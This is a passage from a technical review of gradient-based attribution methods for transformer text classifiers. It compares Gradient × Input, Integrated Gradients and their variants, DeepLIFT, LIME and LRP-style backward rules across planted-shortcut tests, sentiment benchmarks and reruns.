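The standard deviation between methods was 0.25 for the cross-lingual test, but only 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that noise from unnatural inputs dominates the erasure metrics. A wide spread does not prove that a test is better, though, since the cross-lingual test may be separating methods mainly by how stable their signs are. The comparison does not include results for random scores, which would help settle this.

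### Planting the answer

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues trained models to rely on invented tokens, so they knew which tokens mattered to the models. They then checked whether attribution methods ranked those tokens first.

The tokens did not occur in the original data. Bastings and colleagues copied ordinary texts, inserted the tokens at random positions and set each copy's label by one of three rules:

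- **Single token.** One token means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context.** The same tokens decide the label, but only if a further special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the label.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* used BERT and an LSTM with SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. For the two-token rules, it also inserted one of the tokens by itself into some ordinary texts without changing their labels, so the model had to learn the combination. The copies made each dataset 20% larger.

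To confirm that the models used the shortcuts, the researchers tested them on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. Every model labeled at least 99.7% of these texts correctly. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by no more than 0.6 points on average.

Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, counting the top one for the single-token rule and the top two for the other rules. The table averages the published figures over the three datasets. Random scores never exceeded a precision of 0.10 on the LSTM's texts.

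| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Gradient × Input, sum | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| IG from zero | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| IG from a special token | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
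| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

(The IG rows use the logit and 100 steps. The special token is the mask token for BERT and the unknown-word token for the LSTM.)

On BERT, the norm of the plain gradient found nearly all the planted tokens. It clearly beat IG, and also LIME on the two-token rules. The L1 norm did equally well. On the LSTM, Gradient × Input did much better than the gradient norm, which typically ranked one of the two tokens at the top and the other far down. But Gradient × Input still did poorly on the LSTM for IMDB with the token-in-context rule, where its precision was 0.35, compared with 0.67 for IG with a zero baseline.

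Using ten times as many steps hardly improved Integrated Gradients (IG). Whether IG explained the logit or the probability mattered more. On BERT with single tokens in the toxicity data, IG with the mask token as its baseline had a precision of 0.69 for the logit and 0.27 for the probability.

### Why Gradient × Input failed on BERT

Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which carry each vector past a layer unchanged, make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's. That may be why the norm works, but it doesn't explain why the signed mean of the same gradients does so badly.

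On BERT, Gradient × Input and IG from zero have the same precision to two decimals in all nine combinations of dataset and rule. Layer normalisation would produce this tie if the researchers took the gradient at the full vector that enters it. Shrinking that vector towards zero leaves the output unchanged and makes the gradient longer without changing its direction, so IG equals Gradient × Input times a constant. The ranking would then not depend on the number of steps or the choice between logit and probability, which matches the results for IG from zero on BERT.

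In that case the exact scores are almost zero, and rounding error largely determines their signs. Larger gradients have larger rounding errors, so a planted token would still get a score far from zero, but it could land at either end of the ranking. The published ranks on IMDB fit this well. Gradient × Input put the single planted token first in 59% of the reviews. The token's average rank in a random ranking was 120, which implies texts of about 240 tokens. The reported mean rank for Gradient × Input is 106, which is close to the 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 240 ≈ 99 expected if the token came last in the remaining 41% of reviews, and about twice the 50 expected if it were scattered at random in them.

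Gradient × Input probably picked out the planted tokens on BERT but often gave them the wrong sign. This is an inference from the tables of Bastings and colleagues, who did not try ranking tokens by absolute value or by the norm of the products. Either ranking might have improved the method's results.

The test also favors norms, because the planted tokens dominate the prediction and a method loses nothing by ignoring the direction of a word's effect. In an ordinary mixed review, an unsigned method would also give high scores to words that count against the prediction. All the results come from a single training run, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

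Bastings and colleagues blame the choice of aggregation for one study's poor results in detecting single-token shortcuts in SST-2. The study used signed means of gradients and IG, and found the shortcuts only 12 to 13% of the time.

### When the sign has to be right

In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) built a test in which the sign of a word's score matters. They joined texts into "mosaics", half from a target class and half from other classes, and used each attribution method to explain the target class. Each mosaic had four sentences for SST-2 and for a set of tweets labelled with six emotions, and two texts for IMDB. They used only texts that DistilBERT classified correctly.

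Positive scores in the target sentences and negative scores in the other sentences count as correct. TextFocus is the fraction of the total absolute score that is correct, after dividing each sentence's scores by its length. For example, if a target sentence has scores of 3 and −1 and another sentence of equal length has −2 and 1, the correct part is 3 + 2 = 5 out of 7, or 0.71. The printed formula adds negative scores without removing their signs, which cannot be the intention. Scores unrelated to the labels give about 0.5.

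| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| Gradient, Gradient × Input, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Mariotti and colleagues rank IG best overall for its faithfulness and the amount of computation it needs, although LIME did better on IMDB. As a check, they ran IG on a DistilBERT with random weights, and the score on SST-2 fell to 0.51.

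Mariotti and colleagues averaged the gradient with its signs, and DistilBERT also normalises its embeddings, so by the argument above we should expect a score near 0.5. These results therefore need not conflict with the shortcut test, where a plain gradient beat IG on BERT. A norm would not have worked here either, because its scores are all positive and everything in the non-target sentences would count as an error. Even a norm that found the strongest words in both halves of a mosaic would score about 0.5.

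The weak result for Gradient × Input agrees with the shortcut test, which used the same signed sum. DeepLIFT's result may not be independent evidence, because Mariotti and colleagues ran it in a version of Captum from 2024 or earlier, which may have computed something close to Gradient × Input. IG did well with every special token they tried as a reference, so its lead on this test does not depend on a particular choice of token.

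### How much depends on aggregation

On BERT-type models, the choice of aggregation affects the results more than the choice of gradient method. In Atanasova and colleagues' e-SNLI test, switching Gradient × Input from the mean to the L2 norm improved its score by 20 points, while all gradient methods using the norm scored within one point of each other. The same switch raised Zaman and Belinkov's cross-lingual correlation by 0.66.

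The pattern also appears on a newer generative model. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned Gemma-2b (about two billion parameters) and masked the top-scored tokens 10% at a time. A second model filled the gaps with fluent text meant to change the prediction. They recorded the percentage of tokens that had to be masked before the prediction changed, up to a limit of 50%, where lower is better.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
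|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 33.4% | 31.0% | 42.6% |
| Gradient × Input, sum | 40.5% | 36.1% | 43.1% |
| IG from zero, five steps | 45.7% | 43.3% | 43.8% |
| Random | 44.6% | 43.8% | 44.0% |

These figures are for Pythia-1.4B, the smallest of three editing models. Results for the other two are similar on the sentiment data. Gradient × Input with a signed sum beats random scores on sentiment, but the plain gradient's norm does better. On news topics, every method is close to random. IG was run with only five steps, which is very few, so its poor result is weak evidence of how it performs at its usual settings.

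Simple methods therefore got their strongest results on transformers mostly with unsigned scores, often from the plain gradient without multiplying by the input. These results can't be assumed to hold for the signed sum that ferret and others report as Gradient × Input. The sum is still sometimes the better choice, since it did better than the norm on the LSTM with planted tokens, and only signed scores can show which words counted against a prediction. None of these studies tried DeepLIFT with a norm, so we don't know which works better there.

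## Results on fine-tuned sentiment classifiers

Many of the published scores for Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT on sentiment classifiers come from one benchmark. Sanyal and Ren designed it in 2021 to test a new form of Integrated Gradients (IG), and Enguehard reran it in 2023 to test another. On DistilBERT and RoBERTa, both methods did much worse than IG on nearly every measure. On BERT, Gradient × Input roughly matched IG in the original results but mostly did not in the rerun.

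A third paper, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024), left Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT out of its tables and compared its method only with IG and the 2021 method.

### The shared benchmark

Sanyal and Ren tested nine model-dataset pairs, using BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa models that others had fine-tuned on SST-2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes. They used the whole SST-2 test set. For the other two datasets they describe a random sample of 2,000 test reviews, but the Rotten Tomatoes test set has only 1,066, so they probably used all of it.

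Each attribution method ranks the words of a text, and the metrics are computed using the top 20%, or five words in an average SST-2 sentence of about 25. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency delete words, while the log-odds score replaces them with padding. IG also uses padding as its reference input. Sanyal and Ren compute a word's IG score by summing over the embedding dimensions and keeping the sign. This kind of aggregation did badly on BERT in the tests of the previous section.

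The 20% cut-off affects the results. On DistilBERT with SST-2, IG was about as good as the new method at finding the top 5% of words, which is roughly one word per sentence. The new method did better only as the test removed more words.

### Discretized IG

IG computes gradients at points on a straight line between a word's embedding and the reference. Most of these points are not word embeddings, and some are far from any word embedding. Sanyal and Ren argue that gradients at these points are little help in explaining how a model processes real text, because its training did not include such inputs. Their Discretized IG bends the path so that it passes close to the embeddings of real words.

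The path starts at the word and works towards the padding token, usually in 30 steps. At each step, the algorithm looks through the nearest neighbours of the current word (500 in the main setting) and picks one as an anchor. It then adjusts the anchor so that every embedding number lies between the word's value and the reference's value. Any number outside that range gets the word's value, moved one thirtieth of the way to the reference. The adjusted anchor becomes a point on the path, and the search continues from the unadjusted one. The score for embedding number i adds up the gradient at each point times the step to the next:

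DIGᵢ(x) = Σₖ ∂F(xᵏ)/∂xᵢ × (xᵢᵏ⁺¹ − xᵢᵏ)

For the anchor, the "greedy" variant picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and "MaxCount" picks the one with the most numbers already in range.

An ablation casts some doubt on the reasoning behind Discretized IG. Sanyal and Ren replaced the neighbour search with anchors drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. On DistilBERT with IMDB, the log-odds score was −0.834, compared with −0.446 for IG and −0.878 for the best version of Discretized IG. Random anchors therefore gave about 90% of the improvement over IG on IMDB, and they gave about 65% on Rotten Tomatoes, so most of the improvement does not depend on searching for similar words.

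### The original results

The table gives the log-odds scores from Sanyal and Ren, with the greedy variant of Discretized IG. Lower is better.

| Model | Dataset | Gradient × Input | DeepLIFT | IG | Discretized IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | −0.402 | −0.196 | −0.950 | −1.222 |
| DistilBERT | IMDB | −0.197 | −0.021 | −0.446 | −0.878 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | −0.152 | −0.077 | −0.424 | −0.501 |
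| RoBERTa | SST-2 | −0.318 | −0.300 | −0.738 | −0.756 |
| RoBERTa | IMDB | −0.195 | −0.157 | −0.733 | −0.683 |
| RoBERTa | Rotten Tomatoes | −0.158 | −0.150 | −0.368 | −0.393 |
| BERT | SST-2 | −0.502 | −0.175 | −0.670 | −0.879 |
| BERT | IMDB | −0.731 | −0.335 | −0.641 | −1.152 |
| BERT | Rotten Tomatoes | −0.801 | −0.388 | −0.789 | −1.056 |

Exponentiating a score gives the share of the predicted class's original probability that remains after padding the words a method ranked highest, as a geometric mean over the sentences. In the first row, that share is 39% for IG, 67% for Gradient × Input, and 82% for DeepLIFT.

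Gradient × Input beats DeepLIFT in all nine settings, and also on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, winning all 27 comparisons. These wins are weaker evidence against DeepLIFT than they look if the experiments used an older version of Captum. DeepLIFT in that version was close to Gradient × Input, so the wins would mostly show that padding was a worse reference than zero.

Gradient × Input beats IG in 7 of the 27 comparisons, six of them on BERT. It narrowly leads on all three metrics for Rotten Tomatoes, and it also has the better log-odds score on IMDB and better sufficiency on IMDB and SST-2. DeepLIFT does not beat IG in any comparison.

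Gradient × Input even beats Discretized IG on sufficiency for BERT. It scores 0.366 on SST-2, 0.231 on IMDB and 0.398 on Rotten Tomatoes (lower is better), compared with 0.374, 0.240 and 0.416 for the greedy variant of Discretized IG. Its IMDB score is the best of all the methods. Sanyal and Ren write that Discretized IG outperformed the older methods on every metric in eight of the nine settings, but their tables contradict this for sufficiency on BERT.

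### Does the parity on BERT survive a rerun?

Enguehard repeated the benchmark with the same models, datasets and metrics. His main tables use the mask token as the reference, but an appendix uses padding, so its figures should match the originals. Its results for BERT are as follows.

| Dataset | Method | Log-odds (original → rerun) | Comprehensiveness (original → rerun) | Sufficiency (original → rerun) |
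|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Gradient × Input | −0.502 → −0.454 | 0.168 → 0.092 | 0.366 → 0.439 |
| SST-2 | IG | −0.670 → −0.658 | 0.237 → 0.235 | 0.396 → 0.398 |
| IMDB | Gradient × Input | −0.731 → −0.654 | 0.102 → 0.087 | 0.231 → 0.299 |
| IMDB | IG | −0.641 → −0.577 | 0.107 → 0.117 | 0.295 → 0.288 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Gradient × Input | −0.801 → −0.806 | 0.204 → 0.143 | 0.398 → 0.438 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | IG | −0.789 → −0.795 | 0.203 → 0.201 | 0.418 → 0.414 |

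Gradient × Input no longer beats IG on sufficiency in any setting, and it no longer ties IG on comprehensiveness for Rotten Tomatoes. It keeps only its two advantages on log-odds, so across all nine settings it now wins 2 of 27 comparisons with IG instead of 7.

Oddly, IG's scores on SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes barely changed between the two papers. Discretized IG's SST-2 scores match to three decimals, and Gradient × Input's DistilBERT scores are identical on both datasets. So the test sentences and fine-tuned models were probably the same, and the two runs must have computed Gradient × Input differently on BERT. GradientSHAP also got worse on BERT, with its comprehensiveness on SST-2 falling from 0.225 to 0.146, but unlike Gradient × Input, it involves random draws. On IMDB, a different random sample of reviews could explain some of the change, but it is unlikely to explain why Gradient ×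 Input's sufficiency rose by 0.068 while Discretized IG's fell by 0.011.

Enguehard doesn't comment on the discrepancy, and it isn't clear which run is right. The claim that Gradient × Input matches IG on BERT is therefore at best uncertain for two of the three metrics. Gradient × Input's log-odds advantage on IMDB did replicate, but it is modest. Replacing each method's top-ranked words with padding leaves 52% of the predicted class's probability for Gradient × Input and 56% for IG.

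### Sequential IG

Enguehard has a different complaint about IG's straight line. IG moves all the words of a sentence towards the reference at once, so halfway along, the model receives a sentence made entirely of half-words, whose meaning may have little to do with the original. Sequential IG moves one word at a time. For word i, the reference is the original text with only that word replaced by the mask token. Write x̄ⁱ for this text, and the score of embedding number j of word i is

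SIGᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⁱᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ⁱ + α(x − x̄ⁱ)) / ∂xᵢⱼ dα

The word's score is the sum over j, divided by a norm that is the same for every word in the text.

Enguehard points out that the method satisfies completeness for each word separately. Before the division,

Σⱼ SIGᵢⱼ(x) = F(x) − F(x̄ⁱ)

The right-hand side is the change in the output when the mask token replaces word i and the rest of the text stays the same, which is leave-one-out with masking instead of deletion. Dividing every score by the same norm doesn't change their order, so if the integral is exact, Sequential IG ranks the words of a text in the same order as this version of leave-one-out. The three metrics depend only on that ranking.

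In Enguehard's method, a word's total attribution depends only on the two ends of its path, so the sentences in between can affect it only through approximation error. This undercuts his conclusion that keeping the interpolated sentences close to the original meaning is key to good explanations. The gain over IG more plausibly comes from comparing the text with a version that lacks one word rather than one that lacks every word.

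For a 25-word sentence, leave-one-out takes 26 forward passes, while Sequential IG with 50 steps takes about 1,250 forward and backward passes. Neither Enguehard nor Sanyal and Ren include leave-one-out in their tables, so the benchmark gives no evidence that the extra computation produces a better ranking.

Sequential IG beats IG in 23 of 27 comparisons when both use the mask token as the reference. The clearest case is BERT on IMDB, where comprehensiveness rises from 0.302 to 0.364 and sufficiency improves from 0.224 to 0.124. The exceptions include RoBERTa on IMDB, where IG has higher comprehensiveness (0.441 against 0.404), and DistilBERT on Rotten Tomatoes, where IG is slightly ahead on two metrics.

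### Padding against mask

In Enguehard's figures for DistilBERT on SST-2, the choice of reference changes the ranking of the older methods more than any of the new paths does.

| Method | Log-odds (pad → mask) | Comprehensiveness (pad → mask) | Sufficiency (pad → mask) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | −0.402 → −0.412 | 0.112 → 0.112 | 0.375 → 0.375 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.196 → −0.624 | 0.053 → 0.170 | 0.489 → 0.271 |
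| GradientSHAP | −0.753 → −1.32 | 0.191 → 0.303 | 0.328 → 0.258 |
| IG | −0.954 → −1.96 | 0.251 → 0.445 | 0.273 → 0.151 |
| Discretized IG | −1.222 → −1.69 | 0.310 → 0.384 | 0.237 → 0.167 |
| Sequential IG | −1.993 → −2.02 | 0.466 → 0.473 | 0.108 → 0.099 |

With padding as the reference, DeepLIFT is the worst method in the table, but with the mask token it beats Gradient × Input on all three metrics. Across the benchmark, Gradient × Input wins all 27 comparisons with DeepLIFT when the reference is padding, as it did in the original paper. With the mask token, DeepLIFT wins 20 of the 27, including every one on DistilBERT and RoBERTa. DeepLIFT therefore looks weaker than Gradient × Input in the 2021 tables but mostly stronger in Enguehard's main tables.

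The ranking of IG and Discretized IG also depends on the reference. Discretized IG wins 25 of 27 comparisons when the reference is padding, but IG wins 26 of 27 when it is the mask token. Most of the change comes from IG, whose comprehensiveness rises in all nine settings and more than doubles in four. Discretized IG's comprehensiveness rises much less and falls slightly in two settings. The advantage that Sanyal and Ren reported for Discretized IG therefore seems to depend on a poor reference for IG.

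As a result, IG scores much higher than Gradient × Input. On RoBERTa with IMDB, IG reaches a comprehensiveness of 0.441 with the mask token, about ten times the 0.043 of Gradient × Input. Gradient × Input never beats IG in the mask results, even on BERT.

### A change in the metric

Gradient × Input takes no reference from the user, so its results should be the same in both of Enguehard's runs. Its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores match between the two runs for all three models on Rotten Tomatoes and for DistilBERT and BERT on SST-2, but its log-odds scores differ in those five settings.

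| Gradient × Input on | Log-odds, pad run | Log-odds, mask run |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | −0.402 | −0.412 |
| BERT, SST-2 | −0.454 | −0.263 |
| DistilBERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.152 | −0.257 |
| RoBERTa, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.211 | −0.121 |
| BERT, Rotten Tomatoes | −0.806 | −0.438 |

Since comprehensiveness and sufficiency stayed the same, the ranking of the words almost certainly did too. Log-odds is the only one of the three metrics that replaces words with a token, so Enguehard probably switched that token from padding to mask along with the reference. This is an inference from the tables, but it is hard to see what else would change only log-odds.

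Log-odds scores from the two runs are then on different scales. Part of DeepLIFT's improvement from −0.196 to −0.624 may come from the metric, though its comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, which involve only deletion, show that the ranking also improved. The change also affects how much weight to give Gradient × Input's remaining advantage over IG on BERT, which appears only in log-odds and only when the metric replaces words with padding. BERT normally ignores padding tokens and so has little training on them. I expect its output on such texts to be erratic, and the scores for BERT on Rotten Tomatoes nearly halve when the token changes.

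The token does not explain all of the differences between the runs. On RoBERTa with SST-2, Gradient × Input also changed, with comprehensiveness falling from 0.085 to 0.076 and sufficiency rising from 0.398 to 0.426.

### A test outside sentiment

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared four references for IG on BERTAgent, a RoBERTa model that rates how much a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. The mask token, which Enguehard had earlier recommended wherever a model has one, gave the worst comprehensiveness on all four datasets: COVID-19 tweets, sentences from IMDB reviews, sentences from stories about verbal aggression, and very short tweets. Zeros, padding and the average embedding were about equal. The differences were small but statistically significant.

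Aghababaei and colleagues ranked words by the absolute value of their scores, and their model outputs a rating instead of a class, so the two experiments differ in more than the task. Still, RoBERTa was one of the models on which the mask token helped IG most in Enguehard's tables. How much the mask token helps apparently depends on what the model was fine-tuned to do or on how the experimenter treats the signs of the scores.

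They then compared methods, using zeros as the reference for IG and Sequential IG, and Captum's standard settings for DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP. DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP did worst on both metrics in all four collections. Sequential IG was no better than IG, except on comprehensiveness for texts of up to about ten tokens. That exception makes sense if Sequential IG is effectively leave-one-out. In a text of ten tokens, the top 20% is two tokens, and scores from removing one word at a time should be good predictors of the effect of removing both. In longer texts the test removes many words together, and Ancona and colleagues found that one-at-a-time scores predict the effect less well as more words are removed. This explanation fits less well with Enguehard's results on IMDB, where the reviews are long and Sequential IG still usually won.

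### Uniform Discretized IG

Sinha Roy and Kundu object that Discretized IG doesn't control where its path goes. Each anchor depends on the one before it, so the points can bunch together or end up far from both the word and the reference. Their method marks equally spaced points on IG's straight line, then picks a real word near each point and adjusts it, using the same rules as Discretized IG. It also uses mask tokens instead of padding as the reference. One argument for this is that IG works best when the model's output on the reference is near zero. For a 25-token text, they measured an output of 0.05 with all mask tokens and 0.80 with all padding.

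They tested BERT and DistilBERT on the three sentiment datasets, using about 650 reviews for IMDB, and report that their method beat the other two on almost all metrics. However, their IG figures for SST-2 are identical to those of Sanyal and Ren, who used padding as the reference, so the comparison changes both the path and the reference. Enguehard's tables include the missing control, plain IG with the mask token. The next table compares the control's comprehensiveness scores with theirs.

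| Model | Dataset | IG in the 2024 paper | Uniform Discretized IG | Enguehard's IG with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | SST-2 | 0.248 | 0.389 | 0.445 |
| DistilBERT | IMDB | 0.209 | 0.365 | 0.534 |
| DistilBERT | Rotten Tomatoes | 0.208 | 0.273 | 0.341 |
| BERT | SST-2 | 0.237 | 0.293 | 0.345 |
| BERT | IMDB | 0.145 | 0.191 | 0.302 |
| BERT | Rotten Tomatoes | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.307 |

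Plain IG with the mask token scores better in all six settings. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison, because the IMDB rows come from different samples and small differences between the papers' code could affect the other rows. But it suggests that the improvement came from the better reference rather than the new path.

The two discretized methods also have trouble with completeness. Sanyal and Ren chose their settings to keep the average error below 5%, and report 4.9% for the MaxCount variant on DistilBERT with SST-2. Sinha Roy and Kundu report a median error of 33% for Discretized IG on the same model and dataset, and 110% on BERT with IMDB, where their own method had 15%. The papers may define the percentage differently. Sanyal and Ren also found, much as Enguehard did, that giving IG more steps reduced the error (from 8.1% to 0.7%) without improving the log-odds score.

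### Running costs

Discretized IG is slower than IG because it has to search for neighbours and can't process the steps in parallel, since each anchor depends on the one before. Sinha Roy and Kundu found that with 30 steps, Discretized IG took twice as long as IG, and their own method took six times as long as IG. Cutting their method to 10 steps reduced its running time to that of Discretized IG and, on BERT with Rotten Tomatoes, raised its comprehensiveness slightly from 0.280 to 0.285.

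Sequential IG takes the most computation because it repeats the whole calculation for every word. On one Tesla T4 graphics card, Enguehard needed about an hour per model for SST-2 and for Rotten Tomatoes. The IMDB reviews took around two days with DistilBERT and five days each with BERT and RoBERTa, or about three and a half minutes per review for those two models. He suggests using fewer steps on long texts. On BERT with SST-2, reducing the steps from 50 to 10 lowered Sequential IG's comprehensiveness from 0.392 to 0.373, which was still above the 0.351 of IG given the same amount of computation.

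Measured times differ less than you would expect from the number of passes each method needs. Aghababaei and colleagues timed the methods on their dataset of very short tweets, using 300 steps for IG and Sequential IG.

| Method | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.047 |
| IG | 0.454 |
| Sequential IG | 4.655 |

IG took only ten times as long as DeepLIFT, presumably because the graphics card handled many steps at once. At half a second per text, IG is fast enough for explaining a few hundred short texts, so the speed of the simple methods is a weak reason to accept much worse scores. Speed matters more for long documents or millions of texts.

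### No random ranking

Unlike DeYoung and colleagues, the three benchmark papers don't report scores for randomly ranked words, so it is hard to tell whether the weakest results reflect the model at all. DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness of −0.009 on DistilBERT with IMDB is probably no better than chance, since deleting a random fifth of a review would usually lower the model's confidence a little. Gradient × Input's 0.092 on BERT with SST-2 could be well above chance or no better than it. Atanasova and colleagues found that Gradient × Input with a signed mean was mostly no better than random on BERT. If the same is true here, some of the differences between the two simple methods are between nearly random rankings.

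### The same comparison on larger models

Newer work on large language models also uses Gradient × Input and DeepLIFT as comparison methods. *Noiser* (2025) includes both, along with IG, GradientSHAP and Sequential IG, but not Discretized IG, which started the series.

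## Redesigned backward rules and tests on larger language models

Gradient × Input gives wrong scores in transformers because it counts products in attention more than once and because normalisation cancels scores. Since 2022, several groups have corrected these errors while still using a single backward pass. Their methods leave the forward pass, and therefore the prediction, unchanged. They change only the derivative that certain operations pass back, and the score is still the resulting gradient multiplied by the input. These methods take about as much computation as Gradient × Input, so saving computation is no reason to choose a simple method over them when they perform better, as it can be with Integrated Gradients (IG).

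### Holding attention and normalisation fixed

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, rewrote Gradient × Input as a form of LRP and checked each part of the network for whether the scores going in add up to the scores coming out. The totals broke at the attention heads and at layer normalisation. Their remedy, which later papers call CP-LRP, treats two quantities as constants during the backward pass. One is the set of attention weights pᵢⱼ, and the other is the standard deviation that normalisation divides by:

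yⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢ × [pᵢⱼ] fixed

LN(u) = γ × (u − μ) / [√(σ² + ε)] fixed + β

In PyTorch, this takes one call to detach() in each place, followed by ordinary Gradient × Input. It runs at least as fast as the unmodified method because the backward pass has less to compute.

The two-dimensional normalisation example from the transformer section shows what the second change does. The word vector was (3, 0), the position and segment vectors added (0, 4), and the output was ten times the first entry, u₁, divided by the length, 5. With the length fixed, the output is 2u₁ and the word scores 6, which is how far the output falls when we remove the word. For the longer word vectors, of length 7.5 and 30, the fixed rule gives 8.8 and 9.9, which also match the fall in output, while the Gradient × Input score shrank.

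The perfect match is partly luck. Suppose the output were instead ten times the second entry, which would make the output 8. Removing the word would raise it to 10, because a shorter vector gets scaled up more. Gradient × Input gives the word −2.9, which at least has the right sign, and CP-LRP gives it 0. Fixing the attention weights has a similar drawback, since a token gets no credit for its effect on those weights.

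Ali and colleagues ran two tests of their method on sentiment classification. In the first, they started from a text of "unknown" tokens, restored the real tokens in order from highest score to lowest, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. In the second, they blanked out tokens in order from lowest absolute score to highest and measured the squared change in the logits.

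| Method | Restoring, IMDB (higher is better) | Restoring, SST-2 | Blanking, IMDB (lower is better) | Blanking, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.673 | 0.664 | 2.16 | 3.97 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.87 | 2.10 |
| Attention fixed | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.77 | 2.02 |
| Normalisation fixed | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.69 | 1.78 |
| Both fixed (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

Most of the gain comes from fixing normalisation. On the SST-2 restoring test, also fixing attention adds only 0.001, and on IMDB, fixing attention alone makes the restoring score slightly worse. Plain Gradient × Input also does far better than random in these tests, and better than every attention-based method in the paper. This is hard to reconcile with its near-random results on BERT in Atanasova and colleagues' study.

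### Sharing credit between factors

Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024 to give the attention weights back some of the credit that CP-LRP withholds. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove that its rules also amount to a modified Gradient × Input:

- At a product, each factor gets half of the relevance. The backward pass therefore halves the derivative for each factor.
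- At a softmax, the ordinary derivative stays.
- At an activation function g, the ratio g(z)/z replaces the derivative. This is the slope that ε-LRP uses.
- At a normalisation, the standard deviation stays fixed, as in CP-LRP.

Because of the proof, AttnLRP can be run as a modified Gradient × Input. This was 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast as the original software on BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on a one-billion-parameter Llama. The original software computes the relevance explicitly at every layer. In the same paper, "LRP" means CP-LRP with the activation rule added. Ali and colleagues had kept the ordinary derivative for activation functions.

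In the simplified attention layer from the transformer section, a token with the number 2 attends to a token with the number 3 and receives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. AttnLRP assigns 9 of this to the value and 9 to the attention weight, then splits the attention weight's 9 between the query and the key.

| Method | Attending token | Attended token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 18 | 36 | 54 |
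| CP-LRP | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| AttnLRP | 4.5 | 13.5 | 18 |
| Leave-one-out | 18 | 18 | 36 |

Both redesigned methods produce scores that sum to the correct total, but neither reproduces leave-one-out scores. How AttnLRP divides the total among the inputs also depends on the order in which the network multiplies, as it does for DeepLIFT. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues trained two digit classifiers that used attention without a softmax and computed the same function but multiplied in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79, while IG's were identical.

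### When attention compensates

A gradient can also be misleadingly small. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe what happens when a model attends to two tokens that carry the same information. If one attention score drops, softmax moves the weight to the other token and the output barely changes. Write aⱼ for token j's attention score, sⱼ for its weight after the softmax, and gⱼ for the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. Then

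∂f/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ × (gⱼ − gₖ)

If all the tokens with substantial weight have the same g, every term in the sum is close to zero, even if the model relies heavily on those tokens as a group.

If three tokens have attention scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the output is 0.99. Lowering one of the two high scores to zero reduces the output by only 0.009, while lowering both reduces it by 0.32. The derivative of the output with respect to each high score is 0.0045, so Gradient × Input assigns each one 4 × 0.0045 = 0.018, or 0.036 for the pair.

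Their method, GIM, recomputes the softmax during the backward pass with the attention scores divided by a temperature of 2. The weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, and the same formula gives a derivative of 0.030. The pair now gets 0.24, which is much closer to the joint effect, or half that if the code also divides the derivative by the temperature. GIM also makes two familiar changes. It treats the standard deviation in normalisation as constant, and it halves derivatives at products, including the product of gate and signal inside the feed-forward layers of models like Llama. It scores words relative to a reference input, the embedding of a whitespace token.

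Edin and colleagues concede that whether the joint effect is the right target depends on the causal question. If only one of the two attention scores would change in the situation we care about, the small gradient was correct.

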